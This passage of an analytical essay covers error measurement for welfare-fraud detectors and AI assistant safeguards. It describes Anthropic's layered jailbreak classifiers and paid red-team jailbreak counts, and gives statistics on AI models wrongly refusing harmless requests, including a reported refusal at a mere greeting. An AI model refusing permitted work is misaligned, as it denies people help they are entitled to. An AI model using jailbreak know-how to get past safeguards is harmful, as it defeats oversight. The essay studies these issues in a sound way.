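They also cite a finding that 99.4% to 99.9% of predictions by PredPol, the crime-prediction program, were false positives, this time in the usual sense. They blame police departments, which complain when the program misses a crime but not when it raises a false alarm. The incentive is plausible, but most forecasts of a particular crime in a small area on a particular day will be wrong whoever makes them, so the figure alone is weak evidence of anyone's motives.

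### Checking people at random

An office that investigates only the claims it flags can calculate its precision, but it cannot tell how much fraud it misses. It also risks a feedback loop if it trains its next model on those investigations. The remedy, as in DWP's random checks, is to investigate some people whatever their scores, without showing the investigators those scores.

Random checks can give a very different estimate of how common rule-breaking is. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues report in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* that around half of the people in Rotterdam's training data had broken a rule, compared with about 21% of those the city had investigated at random. El Aazani and colleagues recommend combining algorithmic profiling with random samples and selection by experts, so that an office does not keep checking the same kinds of cases.

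How many random checks does an office need? To estimate a share *p* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, the usual formula is

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *m*²

If the office expects 2% of claims to be fraudulent and wants to estimate the true rate to within half a percentage point, it needs a random sample of about 3,000 claims.

The same sample is much less informative about what share of frauds the detector catches, because it will contain only about 60 frauds. If the detector flagged 48 of them, the office could conclude only that it catches between 68% and 88% of frauds. To narrow that range to five points either way, the office would need about 250 frauds, which would require a random sample of more than 12,000 claims.

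Comparing false-flag rates between groups also requires large samples. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of honest people in one group and 7.5% in another, the office needs about 1,470 honest people from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A random sample of 3,000 claimants would include only about 300 from a group that makes up a tenth of claimants, so the office would have to sample that group more heavily. Small audits that find no fraud can be falsely reassuring. If 300 random checks find none, the true rate could still be 1%.

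If 2% of people commit fraud, 2,940 of every 3,000 random checks fall on people who have done nothing wrong. If a check does £20 of harm to each of them, the total is about £59,000, but at £200 it is £588,000. Random audits are therefore much easier to justify if the check is light and people keep receiving their payments during it.

Banks also usually can't tell whether a payment they blocked was fraudulent. To find out, a bank could let through a small random share of the payments it would otherwise block, and refund any losses. If it released 200 payments a month and half were frauds of €500, the refunds would come to €50,000 a month. Some of the released money would go to criminals, which is a serious objection, so the bank might prefer to hold the payments and question the customers.

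A random audit is only as reliable as the investigators' verdicts. Two investigators may disagree about whether a form is suspicious, and neither can observe intent. Giving some files to both, without telling them the files are shared, would show how often they agree.

The system should also give the same result whenever it receives the same input, which an operator can check in an afternoon without knowing who is guilty. The Dutch municipality of Nissewaard stopped using a benefit-fraud algorithm after the research organisation TNO found that it gave different results for the same input, according to another 2021 answer to questions in the Tweede Kamer.

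### Error rates by group

Once an office has reliable data on outcomes, it can compare groups, but different measures can give opposite results. The table shows results for the first version of Smart Check, Amsterdam's model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The figures come from *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports. A "sound" application is one that did not need investigating.

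| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of sound applications wrongly flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of the measures, but its flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong. Someone could therefore use these results to argue that the model was biased against either group.

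The conflict arises because the base rates differ. The figures imply that about 60% of non-Dutch applications and 47% of Dutch ones needed investigating, by the city's standard. With *r* as the base rate, *t* as the share of real problems that the model catches, *q* as its precision and *f* as the share of sound applications that it flags, the earlier formula for precision can be rearranged as

*f* = (*r* / (1 − *r*)) × ((1 − *q*) / *q*) × *t*

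Suppose 60% of applications in one group have problems, compared with 47% in another. If a model catches 60% of the problems in each group, and two-thirds of its flags are correct in each, it will wrongly flag about 45% of sound applications in the first group and 27% in the second. Unless a model is perfect, it cannot have the same catch rate, share of correct flags and rate of wrongly flagged sound applications in both groups when their base rates differ.

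This weakens Cofone and Strandburg's claim that unequal error profiles strongly suggest a principal-agent problem, because an operator who treated everyone's evidence alike could still produce them. But the base rates may themselves be biased if staff were quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, so they don't by themselves excuse the operator. Comparing groups shows who bears the errors, but finding the cause requires further investigation.

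### Attacks by testers who adapt

A detector may do worse next year than it did on last year's cases, because offenders will adapt to it. To measure this, the operator can hire testers to play the offenders and give them invented identities, a budget and a goal, such as getting a benefit payment they are not entitled to. The testers see only what a real applicant would see, and change their approach after each refusal.

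Suppose the detector catches 90% of fraudulent applications in an ordinary test. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, testers who make 20 attempts have an 88% chance of at least one success, and they can then repeat what worked. The useful results are how many attempts they needed, how much they spent and how long the method kept working before the operator noticed.

The operator could also give half of the testers the document it is reluctant to publish. This would directly test whether publication would help offenders, which the four gaming conditions can only help predict. If the informed testers succeed after 14 attempts on average and the others after 15, publication would help offenders very little. If the informed testers need only two, the operator has good evidence for keeping the document secret.

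After fixing a weakness, the operator should run the detector on honest cases again, since a rule that blocks the testers' trick may also catch honest people whose cases look similar. A detector that survives such an attack may still be insecure, because hired testers have less time and motivation than a gang and may not think of bribing an employee. The exercise also measures only missed offences, so an operator that relied on it alone would tend to keep making the system stricter.

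### Caseworkers and appeals

Error rates are more informative when compared with those of the people who would otherwise do the job. In a fair comparison, staff and software assess the same randomly chosen cases without access to each other's answers, and both can flag the same number. Rotterdam did not evaluate whether its algorithms performed better than older methods, according to *gekleurde technologie*, a 2021 report by the local audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam. Without that comparison, a city cannot tell whether scrapping a biased model would make things better or worse. A system that outperforms staff may still be misaligned, because both may be pursuing the wrong objective.

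Appeals supply another measure, and operators usually have the figures already, but the people who appeal are not typical. Suppose an office makes 1,000 decisions against claimants and 300 are wrong. If 40% of the wrongly treated people appeal and 10% of the others do, there are 190 appeals. A tribunal that never errs will uphold 120 of them, or 63%. Now suppose only 5% of the wrongly treated people appeal, because they are frightened or don't understand the letter. The tribunal then upholds 15 of 85 appeals, or 18%, although the office's error rate is still 30%.

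An operator can reduce this bias by reviewing a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed. Michigan's review of its unappealed fraud findings reversed about 70% of them, so not appealing did not mean that people accepted the result. Appeals also leave out everyone who was flagged and delayed but not refused, and they almost never reveal a missed fraud. Appeals are therefore better for finding particular faults than for estimating how common faults are.

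### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam ran more of these tests than most operators do, and let outsiders examine the results. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) reports that more than half of the city's investigations of welfare applications were finding nothing wrong. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of cases, and avoid bias. The Pulitzer Center reports elsewhere that the stated aim was to keep vulnerable people out of debt rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

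The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city chose a type of model whose workings people can follow. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to enforcement staff, who could ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

The city consulted its data protection officer, a privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte, and all three approved. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients and advocates, did not. Its comments led the city to drop some variables, including age, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the project, arguing that profiling every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Because the council objected to what the city was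 trying to do, no improvement in the model's accuracy would have fully answered its objection.

The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The city chose to measure fairness by the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. By that measure, people without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were nearly twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

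The city does not address a drawback of this measure in its explanation. At the base rates implied by the table above, an honest non-Dutch applicant would be more likely to be wrongly flagged than an honest Dutch one, even if the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group. It would wrongly flag 37% of the sound non-Dutch applications and 28% of the sound Dutch ones.

Amsterdam also measured bias in its caseworkers' decisions, which few operators do. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction from the system, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

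To correct the model, the city reweighted the past cases used to train it. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to those from people with non-Western ones. It did the reverse for applications that had not deserved investigation. This almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined.

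In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August, while *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the public Algorithm Register of government algorithms, says it ran from April to July. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly any more likely to be right. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than others to be wrongly flagged.

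The model flagged too many people because more than half of the cases in its training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had been flagging only about 7% of people. It therefore greatly overestimated how common problems were. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags.

The reversed bias is harder to explain, and part of it may be chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the women and 8.2% of the men, a ratio of 1.22. Even if the model was equally likely to wrongly flag women and men, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in five. The correction may also have gone too far, or the applicants in 2023 may have differed from earlier ones. A longer trial could have distinguished between these explanations, and the team asked for another 12 months.

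The sources disagree about whether the pilot fairly compared the model with caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, which made a comparison impossible. The register may explain the disagreement, because it describes an employee checking whether each flagged application really deserved investigation, not independently judging every application. The claim that the model did no better than caseworkers probably rests on the caseworkers' earlier results.

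Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for the city's social policy, ended the project that November. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a pilot in which the algorithm contained "enormous bias". The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte's contract. It went back to screening by caseworkers. By the city's own figures, they were biased against women and Dutch nationals, the same groups the model had wrongly flagged more often in the pilot. A promised report on the caseworkers' bias has been postponed several times.

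The live test exposed problems that the earlier tests had missed, before the city put the model into permanent use. But the register entry, last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use without mentioning that the pilot failed. It still describes the model as better than staff at choosing applications and fairer on almost all sensitive characteristics.

### Rotterdam's risk scores

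Rotterdam tested its model much less and used it for four years. The model, which the consultancy Accenture helped build, scored each of the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. The city investigated an average of about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people a year, along with others it chose at random or by theme.

The model combined 500 decision trees and used 315 variables, including age, gender, the length of a person's last relationship and about 20 measures of language skills. Fifty-four of the variables came from caseworkers' subjective judgements. For certain fields, the model recorded only whether a caseworker had written a comment, so praise and criticism had the same effect. Half of the people in the data had the code "0" in the field for their language, and the city could not explain what it meant.

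Only 52 of the 12,707 people in the training data were under 27, while a representative sample would have had about 880. Yet age influenced the scores more than any other variable. El Aazani and colleagues consider age acceptable for profiling in principle, but this model had far too few young people to learn from.

The city's own evaluation found that the model was 50% better than choosing people at random. If random checks find a broken rule in 21% of cases, 1,000 investigations chosen by the model would find about 315 cases instead of 210. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell called the model "essentially random guessing", which seems too harsh if the extra 105 cases are real. But about 685 of every 1,000 people investigated would have broken no rule, and some of the violations were honest mistakes.

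Braun and colleagues tested the model by changing one characteristic at a time. They made two copies of the training data, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, and scored both. Women were 1.25 times as likely as otherwise identical men to score in the top tenth. People with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely as people with good Dutch to do so. Changing only the gender of one typical 30-year-old man moved him 4,542 places up the list, according to the Pulitzer Center.

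This method separates the effect of a characteristic from the effects of others that tend to accompany it. Parents appeared among the highest scores 1.7 times as often as their share of the data would predict, but having one child explained only a small part of that, since the factor was 1.09 when the researchers changed the data to give everyone one child. Combinations of characteristics mattered more, and a migrant mother was over five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man.

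The test does not need data on who broke the rules, which is useful when an operator withholds that data. But it cannot show whether a higher score was justified. Rotterdam withheld the outcomes, citing privacy, so outsiders could not calculate error rates for any group. Some groups with high scores may have broken the rules more often, or the city may simply have investigated them more.

The city had written a program to check whether the model flagged some groups disproportionately, but never ran it. Its director of income, Annemarie de Rotte, says staff ran similar tests, found differences between groups and removed some variables. In 2021 a city councillor still insisted there was no bias in the model's input or output. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that the city could have identified the biases before using the model, by examining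 its categories. That seems right for the language variables, because their link to ethnicity is clear without outcome data.

Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021. The Pulitzer Center reports that external auditors had found that people could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of the data risked biased results. The city says its own assessments also found bias, which it could not eliminate after changing the variables four times. It began developing a simpler replacement. El Aazani and colleagues concluded that, with models this complex, the city cannot adequately explain to people why it selected them.

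### What an exempt operator need not test

A new version of either city's model would probably be high-risk under the EU's AI Act. Its provider would have to test its accuracy, examine the data for bias, protect it against people who try to exploit its weaknesses and monitor its performance in use. The provider of a bank's fraud detector could sell a model as poorly tested as Rotterdam's without breaking these rules.

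The Act does not specifically require anyone to investigate a random sample, compare the system with caseworkers or publish the share of appeals upheld. The provider of a high-risk system may find it hard to monitor accuracy well without random checks, but could argue that cheaper methods are enough. Amsterdam's comparison of its system with its caseworkers went further than the Act will require.

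The required tests are also better at detecting a conflict between the system's behaviour and its operator's aims than one between the operator's aims and the public interest. A provider measures accuracy against a purpose it has defined, so a detector that perfectly maximises recovered money could pass. A supervisor might still notice the objective in the technical file, but an exempt provider does not have to keep that file.

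## AI assistants that treat their users as possible attackers

Companies that run general-purpose AI assistants, such as Anthropic with Claude and OpenAI with ChatGPT, screen every user's requests because a few people want help with weapons, hacking or abuse. The company is the operator, the user is the decision subject, and the public includes the possible victims of misuse and everyone who benefits from the assistant. The EU AI Act's high-risk list doesn't include this screening, so the companies largely choose which errors to measure. Like shops, though, they have a commercial reason to avoid false positives.

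### How the screening works

Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests. They also add classifiers, which are separate detectors that check the user's message, the model's reply or both. A company can also ban an account or ask users to prove who they are before it unlocks riskier abilities.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers look for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company trains them on artificial examples based on a written set of rules, the "constitution". The version it published in 2025 refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to computing costs. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a much cheaper successor:

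1. A simple detector monitors the model's internal activity while the model writes its reply.
2. If the detector's score is high, as it is for about 5.5% of traffic, a larger classifier examines the whole exchange.
3. The system combines the two scores and stops the reply if the result is above a threshold.

The simple detector can raise many false alarms, because each one leads only to another check. The two detectors also tend to make different mistakes.

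Anthropic paid testers to look for jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to answer despite its safeguards. The table gives the number of serious jailbreaks, meaning those that drew detailed answers to most of a set of forbidden questions.

| System | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
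| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system had the lowest rate of serious jailbreaks, but the counts are small. If it were as easy to defeat as the two-classifier system, testers would have found one jailbreak or none about half the time. The final system also refused more traffic than the two-classifier system. The fall in the refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% probably overstates what the redesign achieved, since the earlier design refused only 0.073% of traffic in this comparison.

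### What a small refusal rate adds up to

Suppose 10 million people each send an assistant 10 messages a day, and a classifier refuses 0.05% of those 100 million messages, or 50,000 a day. If one message in 100,000 is a real request for help with a weapon, there are 1,000 such requests a day, so at least 98% of the refused messages are innocent. At the older rate of 0.38%, the classifier would refuse 380,000 messages a day.

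Over 30 days, the lower rate produces 1.5 million wrongful refusals. If these were spread randomly across users, about 1.4 million people would have at least one message refused, and most of them would have only one. But a weapons classifier is more likely to stop people who work with dangerous materials. If all the wrongful refusals went to 100,000 biologists and chemists, each would have about 15 messages refused a month.

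Such low precision can still be acceptable, because a wrongful refusal may waste a few minutes, whereas a weapon could kill thousands of people. If helping one attacker does a million times as much harm as refusing one innocent person, then under the standard formula for thresholds, the assistant should refuse any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being malicious. The real ratio is lower than comparing a refusal with a whole attack suggests, because an attacker who gets an answer may still fail, and one who is refused may find the information elsewhere.

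### The latest published figures

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which the company released in September, reports tests on harmful requests and on harmless requests about sensitive subjects, across 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic ran the tests on the model alone and again with the system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model on Claude.ai.

| Model | Harmful requests handled safely: bare / Claude.ai | Harmless requests refused: bare / Claude.ai |
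|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% / 99.53% | 0% / 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% / 98.54% | 0.09% / 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% / 99.20% | 0.59% / 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% / 99.54% | 0.01% / 0.59% |

For every model, the system prompt made harmful answers rarer and wrongful refusals more common. If Fable 5.1 received 100 sensitive but harmless requests for every harmful one, the system prompt would cause about seven wrongful refusals for each harmful answer it prevented.

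The figures also depend on what counts as harmful. Many of Fable 5.1's failures concerned illegal drugs. In one case the model declined to give an injection dose but explained how to make injecting safer. Anthropic counted such answers as failures because of their practical detail, though a drug charity might count them as successes. Anthropic says it grades strictly on purpose.

These tests leave out the classifiers that Anthropic adds in production, which can have a much larger effect. When the company launched Fable 5 earlier in 2026, it expected its safeguards to trigger in less than 5% of sessions, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes a user whose sessions nearly all set off the classifier, including one in which he had typed only a greeting.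 Bug reports like this can't establish how often such errors happen.

Anthropic then came under pressure both to tighten its safeguards and to loosen them. After a jailbreak led the US government to impose export controls on Fable 5, the model returned in July with a new classifier that blocks that technique in over 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). Montti (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*, warned that the classifier might produce false positives. In August the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, though it still barred work in areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). A cut that large implies that most of the earlier biology blocks had stopped requests Anthropic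 was willing to answer.

### Why separate scores can mislead

Anthropic tests Fable 5.1 separately from its classifiers, so the model can score 0% for wrongful refusals while the classifiers still block harmless work. In one test, the hacking classifiers caught every harmful example. In another, they blocked less defensive programming than Fable 5's classifiers, but more than Opus 5's. Anthropic says it chose a "wider safety margin" because the new model is better at hacking. These results don't show what share of harmless requests the finished product answers well.

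Error rates can also leave out refusals. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a test in which AI models were asked to screen 200 biological sequences, half of them stand-ins for toxins and half harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 57 of the toxin stand-ins and 37 of the harmless sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 71 and 18 respectively. The error rates covered only the sequences that a model agreed to assess. If Sonnet 5 had wrongly flagged three of the 63 harmless sequences it assessed, its false positive rate would have been about 5%, even though it would have failed to clear 40 of the 100 harmless sequences.

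A weaker answer can also hide a refusal. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that when a classifier flagged a prompt in Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered in place of Fable 5. Claude Code, a programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer. A test that counted only refusals would have missed the switch.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards, so comparing the two shows how much the safeguards reduce performance. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, notes that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of practical computing tasks, because its hacking safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking.

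A joint test would use the product exactly as customers get it and pair each harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject. The assistant would pass a pair only if it refused the harmful request and gave a useful answer to the harmless one. An assistant that refused everything would score perfectly on harmlessness alone but pass no pairs.

Suppose an assistant refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests but also 40 of the 100 harmless ones paired with them. It handles both requests correctly in 55 to 60 of the pairs. If a benchmark mixed those 100 harmless requests with 1,900 everyday questions, and the assistant answered all the everyday questions, its measured wrongful refusal rate would be 2%.

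Users can contest a safeguard only if they know it has affected them. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepts that Anthropic is entitled to use filters that notify users when they trigger, even if they are frustrating. It is more critical of another safeguard, aimed at people who develop advanced AI, which Anthropic disclosed deep in a system card. With that safeguard in place, a researcher who gets a poor answer may wonder whether the model made a mistake or the safeguard interfered.

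### Banned accounts and appeals

A ban harms a user more than a refused message does, because it takes away the whole service. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives figures for the first half of 2026, and Anthropic published the same kind of figures for the previous six months.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
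| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |

Anthropic's account bans rose almost eightfold, and the share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled. That could mean the company made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously or banned a different mix of accounts. It also bans people for opening accounts from countries it does not serve, so a ban does not always mean it suspected dangerous behaviour.

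Users appealed only about 3.5% of the account bans in 2026. If Anthropic was wrong about 1% of the other 11 million, it wrongly banned another 110,000 accounts, more than twice as many as it restored. Many of the 11 million may be spam accounts, whose owners would have little reason to appeal. Checking a random sample of uncontested bans would give a better estimate of how many were wrong.

To appeal, a user must log in to the banned account and fill in a form, according to Anthropic. Users banned for breaking the usage policy can still export their data.

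### Reporting users to the police

US law requires online companies that find child sexual abuse material to report it to a national clearing house. Anthropic made 15,079 such reports in the first half of 2026. Software had matched a file to a known image in 12,614 of them. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new images. This method is more prone to error because it has no known image to compare a file with.

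The rules on threats of violence are looser. US law allows a company to tell the police about an emergency that endangers someone's life, but generally does not require it to. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to report suspected crimes that threaten life or safety, but the Act may not cover every chatbot conversation. Anthropic treats only certain features of Claude.ai as within its scope.

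A mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026 showed the danger of reporting too little. It killed eight people and injured 27 (Van Dort, *Closing the Reporting Gap*, 2026). In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system had flagged the attacker's conversations about gun violence, and about a dozen employees had reviewed them. The company banned the account but did not tell the police.

OpenAI's head of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained in a letter to the Canadian government that staff had not seen the "credible and imminent planning" that the company then required for a referral. The classifier had worked, but the threshold for staff to report the attacker was too high. The ban also failed to keep the attacker off ChatGPT, because the attacker had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released the attacker's name.

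OpenAI has since lowered that threshold. It may now refer someone who has not mentioned a target, a method or a time. It says it would have reported the account under the new rules. Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases.

The letter does not estimate how many more innocent people the company will report. Suppose staff review 10,000 flagged accounts a year, ten of which belong to future attackers. Under a strict rule, they might refer 100 accounts to police, including three attackers' accounts. Under a looser rule, they might refer 2,000, including eight attackers' accounts. The looser rule would identify five more attackers, but police would also receive the names of 1,895 more people who were not planning an attack. Some of them would be writing fiction or describing disturbing thoughts while seeking help. The harm from five attacks could easily outweigh the harm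 to these people, but that depends on whether police respond with a careful phone call or, for example, an armed visit to someone in a mental health crisis. People who fear being reported may also stop asking for help.

### Verified access

A security researcher testing her company's software and a criminal planning to break into it may send an assistant identical requests. No classifier can tell the two apart from the text alone, but knowing who sent each request may help.

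Suppose 2% of the public's requests for a certain hacking technique are malicious, compared with 0.1% of those from verified professionals. If helping an attacker does 100 times as much harm as refusing an innocent person, refusing does less harm than helping when more than about 1% of requests are malicious. The company should then refuse the public and help the professionals.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme works on this principle. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors for suspicious activity may affect legitimate security work. In April 2026 it released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model for vetted users, and planned to extend the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted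 researchers* reports that the company wants to use objective criteria, including identity checks, so legitimate defenders of all sizes can qualify.

Anthropic began more narrowly, launching Project Glasswing in April with about 50 partners, including large technology and financial companies. It later announced plans to add about 150 organisations. By November it had expanded its verification programmes for security and life sciences, through which organisations can apply to use Mythos 5.2, the less restricted version of its latest model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

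Verification moves some of the errors to the decision about who qualifies. A student or freelance researcher may find it harder to qualify than a bank's security team, even if their work is just as legitimate. Users also give up some privacy. A criminal can steal a verified account or work for a verified company, so OpenAI still requires its trusted users to follow its usage policies and also relies on monitoring.

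### Exceptions for governments and the Pentagon dispute

AI companies also make exceptions for government customers. In 2024 Anthropic announced that it could let selected agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, which its ordinary usage policy might not have allowed. It kept its bans on domestic surveillance and on designing or using weapons.

Those limits led to a dispute with the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. Anthropic wanted to keep safeguards in a $200 million contract, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. DW reports that the company refused to let the department use its technology for mass surveillance of US citizens or in autonomous weapons. Tom's Hardware's *US judge sides with Anthropic* reports that the government argued it should be able to use the tool in any way it considered lawful.

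On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" to national security. They told all federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business. The US District Court for the Northern District of California called the official record justifying these measures "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

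A serious democratic argument supports the government's view of the contract. Voters can remove a president, and courts can stop unlawful surveillance, but neither chooses a company's usage policy. Commanders also need to know that a supplier's rules will not stop their software from working in an emergency. The arguments against the government's view are that a company is normally free to decide what it sells, and that a use of AI can be lawful simply because legislators have not yet considered it.

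Government lawyers also argued that AI models are so large and "opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them as it would hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). This problem is real, but other companies' large models have it too, so it does not by itself justify singling out Anthropic.

The courts have been deciding whether the government could punish Anthropic and have not been judging whether the company's limits were wise. In March, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic, calling them illegal retaliation for public criticism (Washington Examiner, *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*). In April, in a separate case about a different rule, an appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of the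 company as a supply chain risk (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, 2026).

Lin made her decision final in late August. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which did not fit a genuine fear of sabotage. Fortune (2026) expected the government to fight the ruling.

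The dispute was still unresolved in early September, and the Washington case was still pending. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* quotes a senior official, Emil Michael, as saying that the designation still applied to the department and its contractors. Lin's ruling does not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and MeriTalk reports that by June the department had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic.

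### Exceptions in contracts and in law

A contractual exception can be much narrower than a statutory one. Anthropic can let one agency analyse foreign intelligence and still forbid it from monitoring citizens, whereas the EU's fraud exemption covers every bank. A company can also change its terms within days, without waiting for a legislature.

But a limit in a contract lasts only as long as both sides accept it. A customer that dislikes one company's terms can look for another supplier, as the Pentagon did. A law against a particular use would bind every supplier and the government itself. The public may also never see a contract's terms, whereas lawmakers debate most statutes in public, even if lobbyists influence them privately.

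Contracts and statutes also differ in enforcement. A company may not be able to see what an intelligence agency does with a model on a classified network. A person the agency wrongly puts under surveillance is not a party to the contract and usually cannot sue if it is breached. A statute can give that person rights, though many national-security exemptions remove them.

Where the law exempts a use, as the EU AI Act does for national security, a contract may contain the only rules written specifically for AI. But the supplier can waive them without asking the people they protect.

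## Oversight without publishing how the system works

A legislature can require the operator of a fraud detector to show it to people who will keep the details secret. This allows oversight without publishing how the detector works or trusting whatever the operator and supplier agree between themselves. If it protects the operator's methods well enough, the last premise of the argument for exemptions, that no milder measure would do, is false.

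### Who could see what

Cofone and Strandburg treat disclosure as a series of choices about what an operator reveals, when, to whom and under what legal procedure. They prefer disclosure to the public, on whose behalf the operator acts, but suggest three other audiences for details that fraudsters or competitors could misuse: independent auditors, an expert public agency and the courts. A court can issue a protective order that lets only the other side's lawyers or experts see a document, or a judge can examine it in private.

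They also suggest that disclosure could proceed in stages:

1. Every operator discloses its error profile, how it calculated the figures, and how outcomes differ between groups.
2. If one kind of error is much more common than the other, or one group suffers more errors, the operator has to justify the pattern.
3. If it has no good justification, it must reveal more about the system, to a restricted audience if necessary.

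The burden therefore shifts to the operator at the second stage, before anyone has proved wrongdoing. Cofone and Strandburg regard a missing error profile as a warning sign in itself, so an operator cannot avoid this burden by failing to measure its errors. They add that lawmakers might ban a system whose operator has no error profile for it.

A law would need to specify how large a difference triggers the second stage. Suppose the stage begins when a detector flags honest people in one group more than 1.5 times as often as in another. If the true rate is 5% in both groups and the office has checked 400 honest people from each, chance alone will trigger it about one time in five. With 3,000 from each group, it almost never will. Different base rates can also produce a gap without any bias, so the trigger should lead to questions and not to a fine.

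Cofone and Strandburg presume that operators can safely disclose a very accurate system, because such systems are usually hard to game. They give a gang's secret hideout as an exception. Police who know the address can identify members with few mistakes, but the gang can move once it learns that they know. Many signs of fraud are also informative but easy to change, such as a phone number that appears on 30 benefit claims, so a benefits office could often justify keeping particular features secret.

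They argue, less convincingly, that the risk of gaming doesn't justify keeping an inaccurate system secret, since it makes so many mistakes anyway. But Rotterdam's model still did better than random checks, even though it was wrong about most of the people it flagged, and the city might have lost that advantage by publishing the weights. A regulator could have made the city fix or withdraw the model without making the weights public.

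### A benefits-fraud model, item by item

The table applies this approach to a benefits office that uses a model to choose which claims to investigate.

| Item | Public | Flagged claimant | Regulator | Court, in a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
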